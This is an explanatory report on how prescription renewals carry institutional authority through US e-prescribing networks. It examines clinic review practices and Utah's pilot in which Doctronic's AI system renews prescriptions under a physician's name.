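# How AI-generated requests acquire institutional authority as they pass between organizations

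## How does a request carry authority from one organization to another?

Organizations act every day on requests from people they have never met. A pharmacy dispenses a drug because a doctor prescribed it, and a bank moves money because a finance director's name is on the instruction. The receiving organization seldom repeats the work behind the request. It relies on the name, the channel the request came through, and the format, which together give the request its institutional authority.

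AI systems now do part of the work behind such requests, and sometimes nearly all of it. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that an AI chatbot called Doctronic renews prescriptions in Utah, with doctors reviewing every order at first and full automation planned. The pharmacy receives a prescription under a professional's name. How much it can learn about how the prescription was produced depends on how prescriptions are sent.

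### One renewal, step by step

A US doctor usually writes a prescription in the clinic's electronic record system, which sends it to the pharmacy as a structured message. The common format is SCRIPT, developed by the National Council for Prescription Drug Programs, a standards body. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, requires SCRIPT for electronic prescriptions under its drug benefit, according to *E-Prescribing Standards and Requirements* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. An e-prescribing network carries the messages between clinic and pharmacy, and Surescripts runs the main one. By its own count, Surescripts processed 2.64 billion prescriptions in 2025, and 98.3% of pharmacies were using it at the end of that year. The company publishes its rules for software developers in the *E-Prescribing Companion Guide*, which it still labels early-adopter documentation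 and subject to change.

Surescripts' *Message Examples* contains a complete sample of a new prescription message, called NewRx. In this fictional example, Mark Jones prescribes Mary Smith 60 tablets of Calan SR, a blood-pressure drug, with instructions to take one tablet twice a day. The prescription also covers two refills, so Smith can collect three bottles in total, enough for 90 days. She only has to ask the pharmacy for the second and third bottles. According to Surescripts' *RxRenewal*, no electronic message to Jones is necessary while refills remain.

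When the third bottle runs out, the patient needs a renewal, which is a new authorization from the prescriber. Many documents and most patients also call this a "refill". If she asks the pharmacy, its software sends the clinic a renewal request (RxRenewalRequest). She can also ask the clinic directly, and it may then write a new prescription.

The pharmacy's software sends the request to the network. According to Surescripts' *E-Prescribing Message Flows*, the network validates the message, then either returns it with an error or passes it to the receiver's system, which acknowledges it. The network finds Jones by his routing number for a particular practice location. Surescripts' *General Requirements* states that if his registration there is inactive, the network may forward the request to another provider registered at the same address. Someone other than Jones may therefore answer it.

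At the clinic the request joins a queue in the record system. A nurse or clerk may look up Smith's last visit and prepare an answer, and at some point somebody approves it. Surescripts asks for a reply within 48 hours. The reply is a renewal response, RxRenewalResponse, and Surescripts allows five kinds:

- approved, when the answer matches the pharmacy's request
- approved with changes, when only the number of refills differs
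- replace, when anything else differs
- denied
- pending

The software, not the person, is supposed to pick the label by comparing the answer with the request and applying the rule. The refills field can mislead users because the same number means different things in different messages. A "3" in a new prescription gives Smith four bottles, the first supply plus three refills, while a "3" in a renewal response gives her three in total. Surescripts tells developers to make the difference clear to the user during approval, which suggests that users get it wrong.

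The response travels back through the network, the pharmacist reviews it, and the pharmacy dispenses. NIST, the US standards institute, explains that the pharmacy can also send a message called RxFill to notify the prescriber whether the prescription was filled, partly filled or not filled. If Jones changes his mind, he sends a cancellation called CancelRx. Prescribers sent 277.8 million of these in 2025, according to Surescripts. The pharmacy's reply has a field for any earlier dispensing, since a cancellation cannot recover tablets that Smith has already collected.

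The dispensing record then enters Smith's medication history. Surescripts delivered 3.79 billion such histories in 2025, and a prescriber who opens one sees the drugs the patient has filled over the past 12 months, according to Surescripts' *Improve data quality & prescriber/ pharmacist collaboration*. An approval given little thought can support the next one, because a doctor at another clinic who considers Smith's next renewal will see that she has been filling Calan SR regularly and may take that as a sign that someone has been overseeing the treatment.

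### Four claims in one name

When the renewal response reaches the pharmacy, the pharmacist's screen has to show or make available the prescriber's first and last name, address and telephone number. Surescripts' *Display Requirements (R.300, R.302, R.316)* also lists the patient's details, the drug, the quantity, the directions, the refills and at least one diagnosis. Every prescriber's message must contain an individual National Provider Identifier (NPI), a ten-digit number for US health care providers. If the drug is a controlled substance, meaning the law restricts it because people can abuse it, the message must also contain a Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) number.

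Jones's name and numbers can suggest four different things to the pharmacist:

- The request came from Jones's account.
- Jones has a license to prescribe.
- Jones made the decision.
- The decision is sound for this patient.

They are easy to run together, because in the ordinary case all four are true. They rest on quite different evidence, though.

The network authenticates the sender of every message, meaning it checks that the sender is who it says it is, and the pharmacist can see that the message came through the network. A pharmacy can also look Jones up in the network's directory by name, NPI or DEA number, as BestRx's *Surescripts Prescriber Directory* explains to its pharmacy customers. But the pharmacist cannot see the login at the clinic. That login is only as reliable as the identity proofing behind it, which means checking a person's real identity before giving them an account.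 Surescripts says that it has obtained formal attestations of identity proofing from every record-system vendor that connects to it for e-prescribing. At least one vendor passes the duty on to its customers. Under the license terms in NextGen's *Identity Proofing*, the customer is "solely responsible" for proofing its own professionals. The pharmacy therefore relies on the network, the network on the vendor, and the vendor on the clinic. All of them may have done their checks properly, but the pharmacist can confirm only that the message came through the network.

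A prescription under Jones's name can also come from someone else's login. DrFirst's *Rcopia*, a prescribing program, lets a provider appoint staff as "provider agents" who send prescriptions for non-controlled drugs on the provider's behalf, and the provider may sign after transmission. New York does not permit this. Cerbo, a record system, also lets a registered prescriber delegate e-prescribing to other users. US drug law calls a person who communicates a prescription on a prescriber's behalf an authorized agent, so such help is not irregular in itself. But it means that the name on a message did not reliably show who had sent it, even well before AI systems.

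CMS warns in its fact sheet that having a National Provider Identifier (NPI) does not ensure that a provider is licensed or credentialed. Knowing a provider's NPI also proves little, because NPIs are public and anyone can search the registry, according to CMS's *National Plan and Provider Enumeration System*.

The network tests the number only arithmetically. Surescripts' *Prescriber Elements* specifies the Luhn algorithm, the same kind of test that catches mistyped credit card numbers. The algorithm takes the first nine digits of the NPI and doubles every second one, starting with the rightmost. It then adds up all the resulting digits, plus 24, a constant for the prefix of US health identifiers. The tenth digit must bring the total to a multiple of ten. Jones's number in the sample message is 1999999992. Its first nine digits give 74, the constant makes 98, and the final 2 makes 100, so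 the number passes even though Jones is fictional. For DEA numbers, Surescripts describes a check of the pattern of letters and digits. These tests catch errors and malformed messages. To find out whether Jones has a license, a pharmacist has to leave the message and consult the state licensing board.

The message offers almost no way to check who made the decision. The closest thing is a field called PrescriberAgent, which "should be sent" if the sender is not the prescriber whose number the message contains. The display rules include this field among the names to show the receiver. But it only covers who sent the message, and a nurse may send what Jones decided, or Jones may send what a nurse decided. Surescripts' description also leaves it unclear whether software can count as the sender.

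The pharmacist would need the request's provenance, a record of where it came from, who or what made it, and who changed or approved it. Parts of that record exist at different points along the chain. Health Samurai's *Pharmacy-initiated messages* describes clinic software that creates a provenance entry when a renewal request arrives, purely as an audit log in the clinic's own database. The network that carries a prescription can also change it. Surescripts' machine-learning tool Sig IQ, which turns free-text directions into a standard structure, augmented 12.7% of all e-prescribing transactions in 2025, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Surescripts Report Highlights Data Quality, Automation Improvements in E-Prescribing* (2026). This may well make the directions safer, but it also means that the person named at the top of a prescription is not always the source of everything in it.

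The pharmacist can telephone Jones and ask. A strict callback uses contact details the pharmacy already held, not the number in the message. This gets an answer from the named prescriber but interrupts two people.

The claim that matters to Smith is that the prescription is sound, and the pharmacist can partly check this without knowing who made the decision. The screen shows the dose, the directions, the diagnosis and Smith's age, and the pharmacy has its own record of what else it has dispensed to her. The pharmacist can use this information to spot a doubled dose or a dangerous combination. But the display rules don't list Smith's latest blood-pressure readings or whatever she told the clinic about dizziness last week. The pharmacist assumes that a competent person considered those, so it still matters who made the decision.

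### An AI agent at three points in the chain

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as sending a request, for a person or organization. Suppose Jones's clinic uses one for Smith's renewal.

The agent's most limited job is collecting information. It asks Smith about side effects and recent readings and writes a summary for Jones. The summary may leave something out, but Jones reads it and makes the decision himself.

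The agent may instead draft the order. It reads the request and the chart and prepares an approval for three more bottles. Jones then only has to sign off, which means approving something that another person or a machine prepared. He may study the chart first, or he may be at the end of a long queue and approve the order quickly. If the agent has misread the refills field, only Jones is positioned to catch the error before the order reaches the pharmacy, where "3" is a normal number of refills.

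In the remaining arrangement, the agent decides. The clinic has set rules for stable patients on certain drugs. The agent judges that Smith meets them, and the approval goes out under Jones's name although he has not seen it.

In all three cases, the pharmacy can receive the same message, an approved renewal response from Mark Jones with his NPI and telephone number. The sample message also names the sender's software, its developer and its version, but this is the prescribing system that transmits the message, and the clinic uses the same one each time. A clinic could type "renewed by AI" into the free-text notes, which the pharmacist's screen must show, but this would be voluntary because none of the fields in the display list is specifically for that information.

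Surescripts prohibits certified software from sending automatic responses to renewal requests, apart from certain denials, such as when the patient has died. It defines an automatic response as one generated "without allowing the receiver to review the request". On its face, this excludes the arrangement in which the agent decides alone. But the rule requires only that Jones have a chance to review the request, and he may not take it. Surescripts enforces requirements of this type when it certifies software, not by testing each message, and says it cannot mandate how users actually work. The rule may well shape what vendors build, but a pharmacist looking at a particular approval can learn little from it.

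The example also shows the difference between authorization and delegation, which are easy to confuse. Authorization is permission to do a particular thing. A "refill authorization" is Jones's permission for the pharmacy to dispense, while in computer security the word more often means a user's or a program's permission to take some action in a system. Delegation is giving another person or an AI agent limited power to act in one's name, as when Jones lets a nurse, or the agent, answer renewal requests for blood-pressure drugs only. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the technical proposals, distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits the authority that passes to the agent.

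Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) argue in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* that authentication or delegation may be necessary for authorization, but that neither is sufficient to establish it for a concrete request. Suppose Jones has limited the agent to patients he has seen within the past year, and Smith's last visit was 18 months ago. The agent's login and delegation are both genuine, but the renewal falls outside what Jones allowed. A pharmacist who could verify only the login and the delegation would have no reason to stop it.

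*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) sets out three things a third party should be able to verify when an AI agent acts for someone: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the agent has permission for the specific actions. Smith's renewal response currently gives the pharmacist only the human's name. Prescriptions for controlled substances already need digital signatures, but a signature does not by itself supply the missing information.

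In computer security, it is called impersonation when an agent acts as its user and outside services cannot tell. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) says agents often work this way at present, and recommends credentials that identify both the user who delegated and the agent that acts. The term does not imply fraud. Jones may have set the agent up himself and be happy with its work, and the pharmacy would still see only his name.

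## How much checking does an ordinary refill authorization get?

In an ordinary clinic, a renewal under Mark Jones's name may come from Jones, from a colleague covering for him, or from a nurse working through a checklist. The few studies of this work suggest a doctor spends one to three minutes on a typical request. In the largest study that counted approvals, clinicians approved nine requests in ten. None of the studies reports how often anyone opened the patient's chart.

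### Requests that software sends

Many renewal requests come from the pharmacy's software rather than the patient. *Management of Non-Controlled Prescription Renewals in a Primary Care Practice* (Farford, Presutti and Crowe, 2018) examined the family medicine department of Mayo Clinic Florida, which had about 34,000 patients. Nearly 75% of its renewal requests were faxes from pharmacies, which sent between 200 and 350 a day. Pharmacy systems sent most of these faxes automatically and sent them again if the clinic had not answered within about 6 to 12 hours, so 32% of the faxes were duplicates.

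Pharmacies also kept requesting refills of drugs that a doctor had stopped or changed. When a doctor changed a dose, the pharmacy processed the change as a new prescription but left the old one on its automatic renewal list and kept requesting it unless the patient mentioned the change. Refusing a request also had little effect. If a doctor rejected one because the patient was overdue for a visit, the clinic recorded the reason in its own system, and the pharmacy sent the same request again within 24 hours. Faxing the answer back prevented a repeat 98% of the time, while telephoning the pharmacy cut repeats by only 38%.

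Farford and colleagues do not report how many of these requests patients had asked for. The department worked largely by fax, so its duplicate rate may not hold for clinics that receive requests electronically. Still, a request that arrives this way is poor evidence that the patient wants the drug or still takes it. The clinic can approve it and the pharmacy can fill it before anyone has spoken to the patient.

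### Who answers the requests

At Mayo Clinic Florida, unlicensed office staff collected faxed refill requests, looked up the last visit and called patients who were overdue. A licensed practical nurse compared each request with the patient's medication list and proposed the renewal to the physician, who signed it electronically. The department tried working without the nurse, but the office staff then sent the physicians inappropriate proposals, so it brought the nurse back. When a physician was away for more than 24 hours, a rotating "doctor of the day", who may never have met the patient, took over the requests.

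Other clinics let staff approve a renewal themselves if it meets a written protocol, a set of conditions the doctors agreed on in advance. In AHRQ's *Scenario*, a sample workflow from the US government's health care research agency, authorized office staff confirm that the patient attends the clinic, check the request against the protocol, and then approve it or send it to the physician. ProAssurance's *Sample Prescription Refill Protocol*, a malpractice insurer's template for such rules, limits refills to established patients whom the office has seen within a set number of weeks or months.

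Some health systems have built the protocol into their software. *Leveraging and Improving Refill Protocols at Your Health System* (Tokazewski, Peifer and Howell, 2022) describes how this was done at Penn Medicine, an academic health system that processes about 11 million refills a year. Until 2018, refill requests reached its doctors with no information about whether a refill was appropriate. The protocols now apply two kinds of rules, and a request that fails any rule fails as a whole. Time rules require a recent visit and up-to-date laboratory tests, and measurement rules require results and vital signs in an acceptable range. The measurements depend on the drug. Beta-blockers, for example, can slow the heart, while ACE inhibitors, another group of blood-pressure drugs, can raise potassium.

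At Penn, 58% of all requests had a protocol and passed it, 24% had one and failed it, and 18% had none. Nurses can filter the queue to show only the requests that passed, and may approve them with a provider's cosignature. If the patient is overdue for a test or a visit, a nurse or medical assistant prepares the order or books the appointment before forwarding the request for cosignature. Requests with an abnormal result or no protocol go to the provider for a decision.

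Tokazewski and colleagues write that "provider verification is complete" for the requests that pass. In practice, software has compared the chart with rules that a committee of clinicians wrote and reviews every year. The nurse and the cosigning provider may add very little clinical judgment about a particular patient beyond what is already in the rules. That may be good care, and it is more consistent than relying on a tired doctor's memory. But a pharmacist who sees Jones's name on the approval will probably assume that Jones considered the patient's case individually.

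Doctors sometimes delegate a large share of refill requests. In two Milwaukee clinics with a dedicated refill nurse, nurses completed 16,290 of 28,874 refills, or 56%, according to Khan, Kram and colleagues (2023) in *Implementation of a Multidisciplinary Medication Refill Protocol*. At Sharp Rees-Stealy, a medical group, a central pharmacy team was able to take on 80% of refill requests under 16 disease-specific protocols, according to Pharmacy Times' *Electronic Medication Refill System Can Improve Pharmacy Services*. AAACN's *Centralized Refill Renewals in a Large Healthcare System* describes a renewal center with 19 pharmacy technicians, 10 nurses and 5 pharmacists, serving clinics across a health system. All of these organizations had set up a delegation scheme and then written about it, so their figures are weak evidence of how much an average clinic delegates.

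### How closely anyone looks

Primary care physicians receive 10 to 25 refill requests a day and spend about 30 minutes on them, according to earlier research that Tokazewski and colleagues cite. That is roughly one to three minutes per request. Several other studies report turnaround time rather than review time. In Milwaukee, the median turnaround was 426 minutes for nurses and 559 for faculty physicians, but requests presumably spent most of that time waiting in a queue.

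The most informative figures on how thoroughly refill requests are reviewed concern drugs like Mary Smith's. In *Implementation of an Integrated, Clinical Decision Support Tool*, Matulis, Greenwood and colleagues (2025) tested a tool for blood-pressure drug renewals at two Mayo Clinic practices in Wisconsin and Minnesota. Before the project, doctors there received requests without the patient's last blood pressure, last visit or laboratory results. The tool placed green ticks and red crosses below each request. A red cross meant that something was missing or out of date, for example that the patient had no blood-pressure reading from the past 24 months or no laboratory result from the past 12.

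Of 19,968 refill requests, only 9,256 (46%) had all the monitoring information up to date, but clinicians approved 17,973 (90%). Matulis and colleagues do not report how many of the approved requests had up-to-date information. Even if clinicians approved every request with up-to-date information, they also approved at least 8,717 (81%) of the 10,712 requests without it.

Those approvals weren't necessarily wrong. If Smith's blood test is late, stopping her tablets could well do more harm than the missing test, and her doctor can renew the drug and order the test at the same time. The clinics had also told doctors that a red cross was for their awareness only and did not oblige them to fix anything. But the red crosses were right below the request and seem to have stopped very few renewals. Matulis and colleagues suspect that full inboxes led clinicians to put speed ahead of detailed review.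 The tool made no detectable difference to blood-pressure control, but the margin of error was about four percentage points either way, so a modest effect is possible.

Finnish doctors have described the same pressure. In *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care*, Oravainen, Airaksinen and colleagues (2021) watched five doctors renew prescriptions, for 31 to 73 minutes each, and then held group discussions with seven others. The doctors knew that a renewal is a treatment decision, but they said it turned into a technical task when many requests came in and time was short. They found renewals easier for patients they knew, and they considered some drugs, such as antihistamines and paracetamol, harmless enough to need little monitoring. For patients they didn't know, they had to judge whether it was riskier to renew without the necessary monitoring or to leave the patient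 without the drug.

The study covered only twelve doctors at one health center, so it cannot show how common this is. Ordinary practice may be less careful than what the study observed, because people tend to take more care when a researcher is watching, and this center gave every resident a personal physician.

At a clinic in Hawaii, 35 pharmacy students reviewed faxed renewal requests before the doctor saw them. Prudencio and Kim (2021), in *Prescription Renewal Request Reviews by Student Pharmacists in a Family Medicine Clinic*, counted 184 recommendations, of which the doctors accepted 128 (70%). Most were fairly mundane, with 75 about the quantity, such as 90 tablets instead of 30, and 43 asking for laboratory tests. Only eight recommended stopping a drug, of which the doctors accepted four, and only seven recommended changing a dose, of which they accepted three. Prudencio and Kim do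 not give the number of requests reviewed, and they had no control group, so we can't tell how often a doctor alone would have missed these points.

Studies of outright errors are even scarcer. Ferrell, Aspy and Mold (2006), in *Management of Prescription Refills in Primary Care*, audited a week of requests at five Oklahoma practices, an average of 63 per physician. Where staff made the decisions, the researchers asked the physician how he or she would have decided and counted every difference as an error. In nearly all the errors, staff refused renewals that the physician would have approved, because the written protocols were too rigid for patients' varied circumstances. One medical assistant, who had worked with the same physician for years, made no errors. However, the method could not detect when an assistant approved a request too readily if the physician would have done the same.

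Nobody seems to know how much checking refill requests get nationally. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), the state body that oversees the Doctronic program, wrote in a May 2026 memorandum that covering clinicians frequently approve queued requests with limited review of recent results. It conceded that precise national data on the depth of review "are limited". The passage cites only an article about health records that do not connect with each other. The studies above make the Office's description plausible, but they come from individual clinics and health systems, several of which were trying to fix the problem.

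### Stopped drugs that patients still collected

A renewal gives somebody a chance to notice that a treatment has ended. ACP Internist's *‘Discontinued’ medications a problem when using EHRs* (2013) describes a study by the physician Adrienne Allen and a colleague at a group practice in Massachusetts. The study followed 83,902 long-term drugs that doctors had discontinued in the electronic record, including blood-pressure drugs, blood thinners and statins. A pharmacy dispensed 1,218 of them (1.5%) at least once in the following 12 months. The newsletter Patient Safety Solutions points out that the study covered only the practice's internal pharmacy, so the true number may be higher. *Evaluation of the frequency of dispensing electronically discontinued medications and associated outcomes* (Copi, Kelley and Fisher, 2018) found that pharmacies inadvertently dispensed 5% of discontinued medications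 at another academic health system.

This can happen without a careless renewal. If Jones stops Smith's Calan SR while she has refills left, the pharmacy can keep dispensing it without asking anyone. Lourenco, Bursua and Groo (2016) described five cases and explained that prescribing software sent new prescriptions and refills to the pharmacy but not discontinuations.

The cancellation message, CancelRx, closes most of this gap. *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* cites a pilot study in which it stopped 92.4% of discontinued drugs in the pharmacy's software, and another study with a success rate of 93%. *CancelRx implementation* reports 59 discontinuations observed three months after a health system introduced the message. CancelRx carried 48 of them and usually found and deactivated the right prescription at once. In four cases pharmacists had to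 match the prescription by hand, which they said happened when it was more than five years old or had moved to another pharmacy. So some stopped drugs still look current in the pharmacy's records, and only the clinic's chart shows the doctor's decision to stop them.

### What a human go-between may do

US rules about who may speak for a prescriber are strict where controlled substances are concerned. DEA's *Role of Authorized Agents in Communicating Controlled Substance Prescriptions to Pharmacies* (2010) sets out what a prescriber's authorized agent may do. The prescriber must personally decide that the patient needs the drug, specify what the prescription contains, and sign it if it is in writing. At the prescriber's direction, an authorized agent may:

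- prepare a written prescription for the prescriber to sign
- telephone a pharmacy with a prescription for a drug in Schedules III to V, the less tightly controlled groups
- fax a signed prescription to a pharmacy, where the rules allow faxing

Schedule II contains the prescription drugs with the highest potential for abuse. In an emergency, a doctor may prescribe one by telephone, but must make the call personally.

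DEA recommends but does not require a written agreement between the prescriber and the authorized agent. Its sample agreement lists the permitted tasks and states that the authorized agent may not make medical decisions or pass the tasks on to anyone else. The agreement ends if the prescriber loses the DEA registration or the authorized agent leaves the job. DEA also suggests giving a copy to every pharmacy that regularly hears from the authorized agent, and telling those pharmacies when the agreement ends.

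The pharmacy receives the copy before any request, so when Jones's nurse calls, the pharmacist can check her name and the task against it instead of taking her word for them. DEA adds that a pharmacist who has a copy may still have a duty to inquire further, depending on the circumstances.

The policy covers only controlled substances, so it does not apply to Smith's tablets. The federal definition of an agent in this area refers to "an authorized person", and the 2010 text does not discuss software in that role. DEA expected electronic prescribing to reduce the need for authorized agents over time.

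In Canada, the Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Can staff in a doctor's office phone in prescriptions?*, updated in May 2026, covers spoken prescriptions more generally. Pharmacy staff may accept a new prescription through an intermediary only in unusual or urgent situations, and the intermediary must speak to them directly. The call should include the reason for the drug and the intermediary's name and credential. The pharmacy must be able to reach the prescriber to confirm that the prescription is authentic. Intermediaries may not pass on prescriptions for narcotics or controlled drugs.

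The guidance also forbids any chain of two intermediaries and counts voicemail as an intermediary, so a nurse who leaves a new prescription on the pharmacy's answering machine breaks the rule. The nurse may have misheard the doctor, and the pharmacist can't question a recording about a strange dose as they could a nurse on the line. A nurse who approves an electronic renewal has no such conversation with the pharmacist. The nearest equivalent is the PrescriberAgent field, which covers only the sender.

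### Refills without a prescriber

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, most US states let pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled, long-term drug without authorization if they have tried in good faith to reach the prescriber and failed. Only Arizona and Oklahoma limit this to declared states of emergency. Utah's rule applies to non-controlled drugs that the patient currently uses and that the pharmacy has on file. The pharmacist may supply 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed.

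The pharmacist uses the dispensing history to decide whether to supply the drug, usually without seeing the clinic's chart. However, everyone involved knows that no prescriber approved the supply. The law covers only one refill, so the patient will soon need a prescriber again. The same pharmacist makes the decision and hands over the drug.

### Should AI renewals have to meet a higher standard?

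Critics objected that Doctronic's AI system did not draw on the patient's full health record from an ordinary clinic. The Office considered making that record, or a free telehealth appointment, a condition of renewal. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one of the two and record their reasons if they declined. The Office argued that a strict rule would hold AI to a standard that several conventional channels do not meet. It pointed out that emergency doctors and telehealth services often prescribe without a long-term record, and that pharmacists give emergency refills without one. A strict rule would also shut people out, since 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, by one estimate quoted in the memorandum.

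The Mayo Clinic figures lend this argument some support. Mayo doctors had the chart, and a summary of it under every request, yet they approved at least four-fifths of the requests with gaps. Having access to a record doesn't guarantee acting on it, and it would be odd to demand the record from Doctronic on the assumption that every clinic reads it closely.

But the memorandum concedes that the comparison "is not a complete defense" of the Doctronic model. An emergency doctor examines the patient, and a local pharmacist may have known her for years. A text conversation with an AI system provides neither kind of information. The Office also accepts that a patient's history matters most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic renews. The routine clinic renewal is therefore the fairest comparison, but the data on it are limited.

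The Office also argues that a full record would add little because the list of eligible drugs excludes those that require routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposes that Doctronic have current laboratory values on file before it renews certain blood thinners, and a recent blood test before it renews chlorthalidone, a diuretic. It also proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. Renewing at least some of the listed drugs evidently did require the kind of information in a clinic's chart.

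No drug list solves the problem of stopped drugs, because a doctor can stop any drug. Suppose Jones took Smith off Calan SR last month because her pulse had become too slow, and the pharmacy never received the cancellation. A nurse at Jones's clinic who compared a renewal request with the medication list would see that the drug was no longer on it. An AI system that had only the dispensing history would see that Smith had collected her tablets on time for months. Smith might mention the change herself, but relying on her to remember is a weak safeguard. The memorandum lists catching stopped drugs among the advantages of a full record, but doesn't mention it again in its case for the softer rule.

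Hasty approvals in clinics are also a questionable benchmark, since the Mayo team built its tool because it wanted better reviews. A fair test would compare how often Doctronic and ordinary clinics renew drugs they should not have renewed, for similar patients and the same drugs. The Office hopes the pilot will produce evidence on safety, but data from Doctronic's patients alone can provide only Doctronic's rate, and nobody has yet published the rate for ordinary clinics.

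## What does a pharmacist see when an AI system renews a prescription?

Doctronic promised Utah it would clearly identify every AI-generated renewal to the pharmacist. Each renewal also reaches the pharmacy under a licensed physician's name and National Provider Identifier (NPI), as an ordinary renewal would. Neither the company's agreement with the state nor the state's published guidance describes what the identification looks like. A pharmacist may see a prominent notice, a line in the free-text notes, or nothing distinctive.

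The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* is a signed contract, despite its title. The Office, the company and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed it in October 2025 for 12 months. Schedule A lists the rules the state will not enforce. Schedule B is Doctronic's own proposal, which the contract requires it to follow. The program went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it on January 6, 2026. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But Utah waived its requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration signaled that it did not plan to intervene.

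### From the patient's phone to the pharmacy

Suppose Mary Smith lives in Utah, takes amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug on Doctronic's list, and has no refills left. Under Schedule B, her request goes through five steps:

1. Smith opens a free account, and an outside company, probably CLEAR or ID.me, verifies her identity. The check must meet IAL2, a NIST standard for identity proofing.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Image-recognition software reads the drug and the dose and compares the name with her verified identity.
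3. Doctronic queries Surescripts for a newer prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, a Utah-licensed physician takes over.
4. The AI system interviews her about why she takes the drug, whether it works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, changes in her health and any laboratory tests she should have had.
5. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, the system sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy she chooses. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician.

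The system may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and Smith can ask for a human physician at any point.

These steps give good evidence that Smith is who she says she is and that somebody once prescribed her amlodipine. The evidence on whether she should still be taking it comes mostly from her own answers. The system can ask about her blood pressure but can't measure it. A commentator quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can.

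Mark Jones, who prescribed the amlodipine, has no part in the renewal. The five steps don't include Doctronic telling him about it or asking whether he still wants Smith on the drug.

### A physician's name and an AI label

Smith's renewal carries the name of a physician who works for Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a licensed physician approves every refill "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". If the approval comes through the protocol, the physician has approved a set of rules and may never have seen Smith's request. Penn Medicine's refill protocols also use rules that clinicians wrote, but a provider still cosigns the nurse's approval.

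In Schedule A, the Division agrees not to discipline a physician who takes part "solely by being the named prescriber", provided that the physician does not interact directly with a patient or another health care provider. The clause makes little sense unless the state expected some physicians to contribute only their names. The clause is also hard to reconcile with the Office's assurance in the FAQ that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals "are untouched". The waiver covers only the Division's enforcement, so Smith could still sue if the renewal harmed her.

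Schedule B contains a binding promise to identify AI-generated renewals, which Doctronic presents as an extra layer of clinical oversight. The agreement covers disclosure to pharmacists in a single sentence, which doesn't specify the label's wording or where it should appear. The requirements for patients are more detailed. Before discussing a prescription, Doctronic must tell patients, among other things, that they are dealing with generative AI and how they can complain. This disclosure must be clear and conspicuous, and the patient must acknowledge it.

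The Office also writes in the FAQ that it designs the pilots "to change as little as possible about how a pharmacist works". That is a reasonable aim for a busy pharmacy, but a label adds oversight only if it leads a pharmacist to do something differently.

There is no dedicated field for AI involvement, so the label would most likely go in the free-text notes. The law firm Quarles asked in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* how prescription records would reflect an AI renewal and whether pharmacies could readily identify one. Neither question seems to have a public answer yet.

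Some pharmacists evidently know when they are dealing with Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page with a status report from about three months into the pilot, reports that some found Doctronic convenient when patients needed a new authorization. They may have learned of Doctronic's involvement from the label or from a patient at the counter.

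A pharmacist who doubts a renewal can call the company, because every company in the program must give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional it employs. That professional need not be the named prescriber, who has a reason to avoid the call. Under Schedule A, a physician who discusses Smith's renewal with a pharmacist is arguably interacting with another health care provider and could lose the Division's protection. The pharmacist may therefore reach a colleague who looks up the case in Doctronic's records. The colleague's answer could settle a question about the dose, but it is weak evidence that the named physician made the decision.

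Doctronic can also give the pharmacist the original prescriber's details on request. Jones may well know more about Smith's treatment than anyone at Doctronic, but he probably wouldn't know about the renewal until the pharmacist contacted him.

### The label and the next renewal

Even a prominent label might have no effect after the pharmacy fills the prescription. Doctronic promised to identify AI renewals to pharmacists, but not to the doctor who later opens Smith's medication history, and neither the agreement nor the FAQ addresses whether the label appears there. The Office's May memorandum on Doctronic, *Policy Memorandum* (2026), describes the Surescripts history as a fill record, unlike a clinic's chart, which contains the clinical narrative. If an entry also named the prescriber, it would presumably name the Doctronic physician, and a doctor at another clinic could easily mistake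 the renewal for a colleague's considered decision.

The doctor can't count on finding notes from Doctronic either. Utah's telehealth law requires providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients, but the agreement exempts Doctronic's AI system from this duty. Doctronic agreed to log every decision point and keep the log available for review, but the agreement does not give other clinics access to it.

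Doctronic's next renewal relies on much the same evidence. Three months later, Smith can photograph her newest bottle, which the pharmacy labeled from the AI-generated renewal, and the Surescripts query can return a record of the supply dispensed under that renewal. Both records are genuine, but neither shows that a clinician has reconsidered the treatment. The main safeguard is a limit on refills before Smith must see a clinician, in person or by telehealth. The agreement sets no general limit, leaving it to the accepted standard of care for each drug.

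### How many renewals a physician reviews

Schedule B divides the pilot into three phases. In the first, physicians review every AI-generated renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, they review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it goes to the pharmacy, when the patient may already have the tablets. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. They also analyze the escalated cases every quarter and the system's overall performance every year.

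Accounts of the second phase differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that Doctronic would check a 10% sample at that stage, which would leave 900 of every 1,000 renewals unseen by a physician. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes a clinician's review soon after the system issues the prescription, which fits the agreement.

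The Office has since tightened the requirements for moving to the second phase. According to the FAQ, each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the Office's approval. The FAQ does not define the groups. If they are the classes in the agreement's drug list, there are at least nine, and physicians would have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group advanced.

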